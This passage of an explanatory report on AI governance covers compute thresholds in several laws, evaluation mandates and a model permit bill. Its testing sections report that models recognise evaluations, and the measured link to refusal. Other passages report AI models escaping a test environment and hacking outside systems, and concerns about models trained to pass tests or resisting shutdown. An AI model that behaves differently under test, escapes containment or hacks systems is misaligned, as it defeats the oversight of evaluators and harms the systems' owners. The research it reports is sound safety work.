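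The link between compute and danger is looser. More compute reliably reduces a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors usually bring better capabilities, and better capabilities usually bring more risk. In a longer paper of July 2024, Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that none of these correlations is perfect and called compute a "very crude proxy for risk". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A company can therefore know how much compute its next model will use without knowing what the model will be able to do.

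### Where the numbers came from

No experiment had found that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues had offered 10^26 only as an example in July 2023. A year later, the computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that no policy had justified its choice of number.

The thresholds are easier to understand relative to the models of 2023. According to Pistillo and colleagues, 10^26 was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, so the order's drafters had set their threshold a little above any model then in use. Scott Wiener, who used the same number in SB 1047, argued in a letter quoted by ABC News that a law could safely exclude existing models because developers had already tested them for highly hazardous capabilities.

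The EU's negotiators, who reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, low enough to include GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* quotes the European Commission's explanation that the capabilities of models above 10^25 are "not yet well enough understood". That is a reason to have a threshold near the frontier, but not a reason to choose 10^25 over, say, 5 × 10^24.

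*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares thresholds set above, at and below the frontier. A threshold above the frontier targets new capabilities that are hard to predict, while one at the frontier allows for the possibility that current models are already dangerous. The paper calls a threshold below the frontier the most cautious choice but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens.

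The order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because specialised models need much less compute. Pistillo and colleagues mention MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs. When researchers used it to search for poisons instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules in less than six hours. But officials would have trouble checking whether a model's training data was "primarily" biological, and a developer could mix in enough ordinary text with the genetic data that the higher general threshold applied instead.

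Later drafters mostly reused these powers of ten, and several added other kinds of tests. Most of the details below come from comparisons by Pistillo and colleagues and by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

| Measure | Main compute test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | 10^23 for mainly biological data |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | The Commission can add models below the line |
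| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model |
| US Treasury rule on investment in China, January 2025 | 10^25 for a ban, 10^23 for notification | 10^24 for a ban if the data is mainly biological |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 (withdrawn that May) | 10^26 | |
| California SB 53, in force January 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
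| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million; models distilled from covered ones |

These numbers differ in legal force. The EU presumes that any model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, which brings additional duties, but the provider can contest the presumption. Under the Treasury's rule, crossing the same number can make an investment illegal.

### How many models exceed each line

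At first the thresholds applied to almost no models. Hooker pointed out that no deployed model met the order's threshold in July 2024. Heim and Koessler found that by then one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed 10^25, and that a few others, including GPT-4, probably had too.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that, by April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26. The research group Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released that February, as the first above 10^26.

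The figures for late 2026 are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (about 10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the central projection is roughly right, a 10^26 threshold now covers about as many models as a 10^25 threshold did in the spring of 2025. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

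Regulators could face more models than these figures suggest. Epoch AI counts a model and its later refinements as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, are a single entry, though a law might treat them as two. The projections also cover only notable models, which matters most for low thresholds. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025, and fewer than half of them met Epoch AI's criteria for notable models.

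The counts rise because developers have increased the compute used for leading models four- or fivefold each year. A threshold just above the frontier in 2023 was therefore well below it by 2026.

In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks wrote that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He later put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the bill's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

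Sacks has a point about the distance. Heim estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost $7 million, and the compute a dollar buys was doubling about every two years. At that pace, the same run would cost a little over $3 million by late 2026, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

How much it matters that a compute threshold covers too many companies depends on what the law requires of them. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that if companies only have to register models that cross the threshold, covering too many creates some unnecessary paperwork. They would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before a government used the same threshold to stop companies from deploying models.

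### Dangerous models below the line

A fixed threshold also misses more models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in December 2026, below both the EU and US thresholds. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many frontier models while still missing dangerous models behind the frontier.

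Hooker's evidence for a weak link between size and performance comes largely from a public leaderboard of open models, where Falcon 180B scored well below Llama-3 8B. But the laws measure compute, and the gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in parameters. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Falcon therefore had 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. Llama's higher score still supports Hooker's main point that data and training methods matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, since both models were below 10^25 FLOP.

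Defenders of thresholds reply that new dangers should appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that, although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. This is a good argument for using compute to find a dangerous capability when it first appears. As with licensing, though, thresholds mostly delay the problem, because a few years later models trained with less compute will have the same capability. Lowering the threshold to cover them would mean supervising a very large number of developers.

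Developers can also make a capable model with relatively little compute by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes how a company might use this under the AI Act. The company trains a "teacher" model above 10^25 FLOP but never offers it in the EU, then uses it to train a nearly as capable "student" below that threshold and sells the student there. The Commission could still classify the student as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but officials would first have to notice and test it.

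Compute used after the main training run creates a similar gap. Some techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools, can help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and a few can help as much as a more than 20-fold increase, according to Pistillo and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the main run, so it would barely change the total number of operations counted toward a threshold.

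Users can also let a model work on a problem for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) warns that this could let a model below a training threshold match models above it. Ord shows results that kept improving as the compute spent on answers grew by a factor of 10,000, but doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute.

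Counting this compute toward the threshold would remove much of the measure's appeal. A developer cannot know before training how much compute each customer will later use, and the legal status of the same model would depend on how somebody used it.

### What counts as training compute

The simple formula is easy to misapply, even to a model whose details are public. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the 37 billion active parameters and 6 × 10^25 with all 671 billion. The first figure is correct and puts the model below the EU's threshold, but an official who used the total parameter count would put it at about six times the threshold.

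Laws also differ in which operations they count. Researchers usually count only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from its main body of text. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, because a company might otherwise have to report again for every fine-tuned version. Their rule is easier to apply, but an agency would see less of the total compute as developers move more of it into later stages of training.

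Deciding how much compute to count is even harder when several models work together. Harned describes how researchers combined six open models, passing some models' answers to others, and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a chat benchmark that measured the quality of answers, not danger. Nobody trained the combination as a single model, so a law written for training runs has no obvious total to compare with its threshold.

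Hooker worries that vague definitions will encourage developers to game the compute count. Heim answers that a company cannot cut compute without making its model worse, at least while it uses the same methods. That is convincing for large cuts, but a company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could drop 5% of its training tokens and stay below a 10^26 threshold with little harm to the model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that such a company might also skip training that would have made the model less biased or less error-prone.

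Outsiders would have trouble catching this, because leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI has looked for models above 10^25 FLOP partly by searching for models whose benchmark scores match those of models known to have crossed that threshold. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it would be awkward for a regulator, because the reason for using compute was to avoid relying on capability tests.

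### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept many of these criticisms and conclude that regulators should use a threshold only to pick out models for a closer look, with capability tests then determining most of the safeguards. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks. Officials use that number as a starting point, not as the point at which a platform becomes dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, but Heim is one of those colleagues, so the two papers are not independent support.

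Compute thresholds are probably best used as a first filter. That use also addresses a question from the investor Ben Horowitz, an opponent of SB 1047, who asked on a podcast whether a model of 10^26 FLOP might be what it takes to "cure cancer". Under a first filter, a company could train that model but would have to report or test it. However, if the tests that follow are poor, officials will know which models are the largest but little about which are dangerous.

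Hooker would replace the single fixed number with an index that combines several measures, and with a threshold that adjusts each year to the models released. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker led a research non-profit, also recommends thresholds that move. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while a fixed threshold would cover a rapidly growing number.

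An agency could plan its staffing around that figure. But the rule depends on which developers are ahead, and a model that could help build a weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which its owner may be keeping secret.

### Money tests and updating clauses

Legislators chose simpler additions. The amended SB 1047 applied to models above 10^26 FLOP only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. At Heim's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the spending test was already the stricter of the two. It would also have raised the effective threshold automatically as chips improved. A rising threshold protects small companies as computing gets cheaper, but better algorithms are meanwhile reducing the compute needed to reach dangerous capabilities.

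New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, used the same two tests and added models distilled from covered ones. An Arizona bill copied all three criteria, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The distillation clause closes much of the gap that Harned described, if officials can establish which models were distilled from which.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, based part of its test on the company rather than the model. A developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology. An earlier version set the figure at $100 million. The purpose was to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a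 California Assembly committee analysis.

Revenue is easy to check, and it does not change when a company finds a more efficient algorithm. But a new company with no revenue could raise several billion dollars from investors and train one of the world's most capable models. SB 53 would treat that company as a frontier developer but would not impose the heavier duties on it.

Most of these laws also let a government body change the threshold. Biden's order gave that power to the Commerce Department, and the AI Act gives it to the European Commission, which can raise or lower the threshold. The Commission had not changed it by October 2026, when *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the EU threshold as 10^25.

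California's legislators were less willing to delegate. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, according to a later California Assembly analysis, and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. They therefore keep control of the law's scope, but have to pass another bill whenever the definition of a covered developer goes out of date.

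The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders could verify it (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). These are the practical advantages of using training compute, so the department would find it hard to recommend a very different definition.

### Much lower limits in MIRI's example treaty

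The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, has proposed far lower thresholds for an international agreement. The agreement described in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and inspectors could monitor and pause them. People could keep using existing models, but further training of any model above 10^23 FLOP would be illegal.

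MIRI's proposed ban would start at a hundredth of the American threshold, where a training run costs around $1 million. It would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI does not think such models are dangerous in the sense it cares about. It chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, and because it expected one or two years of further progress before an agreement took effect.

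Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements should generally come with higher thresholds, to minimize the damage from using a crude measure. MIRI combines the strictest requirement, a ban, with the lowest threshold. They disagree mostly about which mistake is worse. A reporting rule that covers a harmless model wastes some time, whereas MIRI believes that missing a single superintelligence could be irreversible.

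The agreement also restricts research on better algorithms, because otherwise the models that developers could train with 10^24 FLOP would become more capable every year. This addresses the main weakness of a fixed threshold, but it requires governments to police research as well as chips. Even with these restrictions, MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to produce superintelligence with existing algorithms and data.

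Enforcement would also be harder at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^26. The proposal would monitor clusters down to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, and MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably cannot be monitored reliably. Its calculation that 16 chips would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP assumes they run at full theoretical speed. At 40% of that speed, they would need five years, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about a month.

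## Evaluation mandates from 2023 to 2026

Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but not what to look for in them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed what to look for in May 2023, the month of Altman's Senate testimony. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Whittlestone and Clark, who two years earlier had asked governments to monitor AI.

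### What to test, and what to do with the results

Shevlane and colleagues called for two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to use such abilities harmfully, such as by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals nobody gave it.

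Their nine dangerous capabilities included exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping build weapons, developing other AI systems and spreading to other computers. They also listed the ability to tell training, testing and real use apart, because a model that can do so might behave differently in each.

They suggested that developers interpret the results by assuming that someone will misuse the model or that the model has bad goals, and asking whether its capabilities would then be enough for extreme harm. If so, they said, the developer should release it only with very strong controls on misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations.

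Testing would affect decisions throughout a model's life. Before a large training run, a developer would test weaker models for early signs of danger, then repeat the tests at intervals during the run. A bad enough result would delay or pause training. Before release, the developer's staff, independent researchers and outside auditors would all test the model, and a regulator might set a minimum time for this testing. The developer would start with a small release, widen access as evidence of safety built up, and keep testing afterwards.

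This paper ranked as a policy memo on the scale of readiness. Shevlane and colleagues asked policymakers to require outside audits of highly capable models and to make clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed, but they did not draft a statute, choose a regulator or set a failing score. ARC Evals, a non-profit team now called METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to spread on their own, so companies could promise to test without waiting for someone to invent a procedure.

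### Promises made in 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders test new models before release for risks including biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, and to publish reports on significant new models. Eight more companies joined in September. The testing promise covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and companies faced no specific penalty for breaking it.

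These risks closely match some of the capabilities Shevlane and colleagues had listed two months earlier. But three of the seven companies employed people who had worked on that list, so both documents may reflect what the companies were already planning.

The British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and a smaller group of governments and developers agreed that governments would help test new models before and after release. Britain turned an existing taskforce into an AI Safety Institute to do this work, and the United States announced its own institute within NIST. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI and was one of Shevlane's co-authors, became the British institute's chief technology officer.

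The companies were slow to provide access. In April 2024, Politico reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not yet let the British institute test a model before release. But the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested a model from each company.

### Testing, reporting and passing

A company that breaks a promise to test its model loses some of its reputation. A company with a duty to report must hand over whatever test results it has, even if they are few or alarming. A duty to pass the tests is a form of licensing, because the company cannot put the model on the market until it meets a standard.

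| Measure | Must the company test? | Must it report to government? | Must the model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Promised | No, but it promised public reports | No |
| China's interim measures, August 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly on what it says |
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked) | Not clearly | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Park agreement, November 2023 | Promised to work with government testers | No | No |
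| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | Yes | Yes | No fixed score |

American and European drafters have avoided a duty to pass, and there are good technical reasons for their caution.

### No agreed pass mark

Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of a set of expert virology questions. Whether that is dangerous depends on what a user could already learn from textbooks, whether the hard part of making a weapon is knowledge or laboratory skill, and how well the model's safeguards hold. Guha and colleagues had already found that uniform criteria for audits were hard to define. Governor Newsom requested an expert review in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, still described a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

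*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set their own capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards, and committed to withhold a model that lacks those safeguards. A regulator could adopt these levels, but they differ between companies, and each company can revise its own. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability level without them.

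### Limited access for outside testers

Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace a developer's own testing, because its staff know how they built the model and can examine it more closely than outsiders who access it over the internet. But a developer also has a commercial interest in good results. Outsiders without that interest may get little information about the model and little time to test it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months for earlier ones.

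Legislators could fix this by setting a minimum testing period and specifying what access a tester must receive. These rules would be easier to set than a pass mark because they wouldn't depend on agreement about how dangerous the model is.

### What a test cannot rule out

A test can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt might have revealed it. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. A regulator who had certified its limits before then would have been wrong, even though nobody had changed the model.

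Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester would need to run about 30,000. A popular model handles far more than 30,000 tasks in a day.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can now recognise tests fairly reliably. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outperformed that company's older ones.

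Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they acted on it. In November 2026, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) examined the link with behaviour. The researchers gave harmful requests to open-weight models that write out their reasoning, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Another model marked the sentences in which the reasoning mentioned a possible test. The researchers then found the 5,000 neurons (small units inside the model) whose activity differed most between those sentences and the rest of the reasoning, and held each neuron at its usual level for the rest of the reasoning.

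Before this change, the models mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the set of requests. Afterwards, they mentioned one in at most 1.4% of runs. Holding randomly chosen neurons steady had little effect.

QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the change, even in runs where it had not mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues estimated that the model's written remarks about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. About half arose because the same neurons also promote refusal directly, so the experiment had weakened the model's tendency to refuse along with its awareness of the test.

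This result complicates the findings of *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), which steered models away from test awareness and measured how they then handled harmful requests. Some of the changes it reported may have had the same two causes. The result also suggests that testers cannot solve the problem by discarding runs in which a model mentions a test. The detailed analysis covers one fairly small model, though, and frontier models may differ.

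When models openly say they are being tested, the effect on an average score may not be very large. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published with the British institute in May 2026, found that models mentioned a test in about 3% to 6% of runs and refused 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one point. But models mentioned tests much more often in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and neither study counted awareness that a model never puts into words.

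A regulator would have trouble knowing how far to trust a good test result. The British institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its simulations, but also that every model it tested could reliably tell those simulations from real use when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned the test so often that the results would have been unreliable. A law that requires models to pass an evaluation would have to specify what happens when a competent tester cannot reach a verdict.

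### The EU's testing duties

EU lawmakers made testing compulsory without solving these problems. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods (including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act does not list particular tests or set a passing score.

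A code of practice from July 2025 adds much of the detail. A company that signs it has to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company sets its own limit in advance on how much risk it will accept, though officials can challenge that limit. It then tests the model against the limit and reports to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. It also has to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

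The code is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta did not sign, and companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

The AI Office could not force companies to cooperate until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials still prefer to start with technical talks and will use their new powers if talks are not enough.

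If the office doubts a company's tests for biological weapons, it can demand the records. If the records are inadequate, or if the EU's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself, appoint outside experts and require access, including to source code. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may be able to avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

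These powers go well beyond those in the American executive order, because officials can run their own tests. But Christoph reports that the unit supervising the largest models is small and that few independent evaluators are qualified to help. He cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Officials may also struggle to prove that a company's testing fell short of the state of the art while experts disagree about what that is.

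*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first real case began in October 2026 with an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, after their AI agents had hacked other companies, although lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. This pace is not especially slow compared with early enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining similar powers under that act, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

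### What the British and American institutes can demand

Neither the British nor the American institute can make a company hand over a model for testing. Parliament has not given the UK AI Security Institute that power. The American institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, depends on agreements with companies, and Trump's executive order of June 2026 left the sharing of frontier models voluntary.

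One argument for this arrangement is that a company may show more to a body that cannot punish it. The British institute has tested some of the world's most capable models despite having no legal powers. But the company that most needs outside testing may be the least willing to accept it.

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) predicted that voluntary sharing would probably become inadequate as companies had more to lose from openness. It recommended that the White House science office and CAISI plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary methods failed. Two years after the Bletchley Park summit, CNAS was still asking the American government to prepare a testing mandate for use in a crisis.

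### Whether a mandate can come before the science

Supporters of mandates reply that waiting for mature tests could mean waiting indefinitely, because companies control most of the models and data that researchers need to develop them. They argue that requiring tests would create demand for better methods and supply the evidence to improve them. For a similar reason, Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy", which includes publishing more information, protecting outside testers from legal threats and collecting reports of harm. They do not endorse any particular bill.

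Drug regulation offers some support for requiring evaluations before the methods are settled. In 1962, Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Many companies had not been running trials of that quality, and the FDA did not define the phrase in detail until 1970. The law helped to make rigorous trials routine. But researchers had been running randomised trials since the 1940s, so Congress was spreading a method that already worked, whereas nobody yet has a comparably trusted way to test an AI model that may recognise that it is being tested.

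The progress in AI testing since 2023 also only partly supports the case for mandates. The British institute built Inspect, free evaluation software that both Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues used. Two of the institute's researchers also worked on Li and colleagues' benchmark. Government testing has therefore helped to produce better tests. But the institute relied on public money and voluntary access, so its work is a good argument for funding evaluation research and weaker evidence on whether compulsion would speed it up. The EU's mandate is better evidence in principle, but it has applied for only 16 months, and outsiders can see little of what companies have changed because of it.

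A mandate could also make tests less informative. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers might train models to pass, and compared this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions only when they detected a test. Keeping some tests secret would make it harder to train on them directly, but a model could still recognise that it was being tested. Models can also become more likely to mention tests even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that mentions of a test rose about 1.5-fold on average during the reinforcement learning stage of training for OLMo 3.1, an open model. A testing method that works on one generation of models may therefore fail on the next before legislators can amend the law.

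Compulsory testing also has to be safe. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread on its own could cause it to spread. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into an outside system, so any mandate now needs rules for containment as well as for testing.

As with licensing, the argument for acting before a crisis is much weaker for requiring developers to pass evaluations than for requirements that officials can already check. Officials can already check whether developers run tests, keep records and give outsiders access, and these requirements would produce information that any later standard would need.

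## Complete bills and their revisions, 2024 and 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing framework of September 2023 fitted on one page, so critics had little wording to attack. Two complete bills followed in early 2024. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate on 7 February, and the Center for AI Policy launched a model bill for Congress on 9 April. Opponents could quote individual clauses from these bills, and Wiener rewrote much of SB 1047 before it reached the governor.

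### The Center for AI Policy's permit system

The group's Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would have created a federal agency to regulate frontier models, under a head chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the text section by section. It sorted AI systems into four tiers:

- **Low concern.** Developers of systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP had no duties.
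- **Medium concern.** Above that line, a developer registered its training plan and tested the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any of the bill's benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, the developer had to stop training and report it.
- **High concern.** Systems with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities near the frontier, needed permits.
- **Extremely high concern.** The agency had 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to say when, if ever, anyone could deploy such a system.

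A high-concern system would need four permits, covering the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. The developer would have to reapply after any substantial change to the model or its users. Three randomly selected human "AI judges" would score each application within 60 days. They would consider the developer's cybersecurity, its predictions of the model's capabilities, and its plan to stop the model escaping during training. A rejected developer could appeal within the agency and then go to court.

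This settled questions that earlier licensing proposals had left open, such as who decides, how quickly, and what a rejected company can do. The agency would still have to decide what score was good enough, in criteria it would write and update at least once a year.

The bill made developers strictly liable for harm, with an exception for honest error, and let injured people sue them directly. A developer that trained a model after the agency had refused a permit risked 10 to 25 years in prison. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, during which the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt all frontier development.

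### What close readers found

Some of the problems were drafting mistakes that an editor could easily fix. The bill required developers to register a model's final benchmark scores before they had trained it. Using or improving a frontier model after being refused a permit was a felony, but doing so without ever requesting one seemed to be a misdemeanour, so a developer that expected a refusal had a reason not to apply.

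Other clauses were deliberate and harder to defend. When Congress strikes down a federal rule, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form, but the bill would have let this agency reissue such a rule after changing one threshold or consequence by 20%. Neil Chilson, who had testified against Biden's order, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. thezvi liked the bill overall but agreed that the 20% clause should go. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute objected to the permits themselves as an unconstitutional prior restraint, an argument that depends on courts treating the release of a model as speech.

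Chilson expanded on his criticism in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that the agency would regulate even weather forecasting, that open-source projects would have to verify their users' identities, and that the agency's head could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months without the president's approval. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill exempted weather models, that open-source projects would pay no application fees, and that the emergency powers lapsed after two months unless the president approved them.

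According to thezvi, weather forecasting systems qualified for a fast-track form of under two pages, which does not quite match either man's account. The fee waiver also does not address the concern about open source. By thezvi's count, a high-concern model with open weights would fail five of the eight tests for deployment, because its developer cannot trace users, monitor them or switch the model off. Even by Green-Lowe's figure, one official could have stopped an industry for two months.

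The more difficult question was how much discretion the agency should have. Its judges could consider an applicant's reputation and willingness to carry out its plans. Without such judgement, a developer could satisfy every written rule and still behave recklessly. But thezvi pointed out that an administration could use the same criterion to refuse a permit to someone it disliked, and gave Elon Musk as an example. This discretion was probably hard to avoid, because there was no agreed safety standard to write into the bill instead.

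### A bill kept ready for a crisis

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to pass its bill immediately but did not count on it. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text and offered help adapting it. In a 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe said the aim was to make Congress familiar with the proposals, so that members would have a solid plan ready if a "warning shot" or other disaster made them want to act. He thought advocates had wasted one such opportunity in the spring of 2023, when Congress was alarmed but the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer and no political network to support one.

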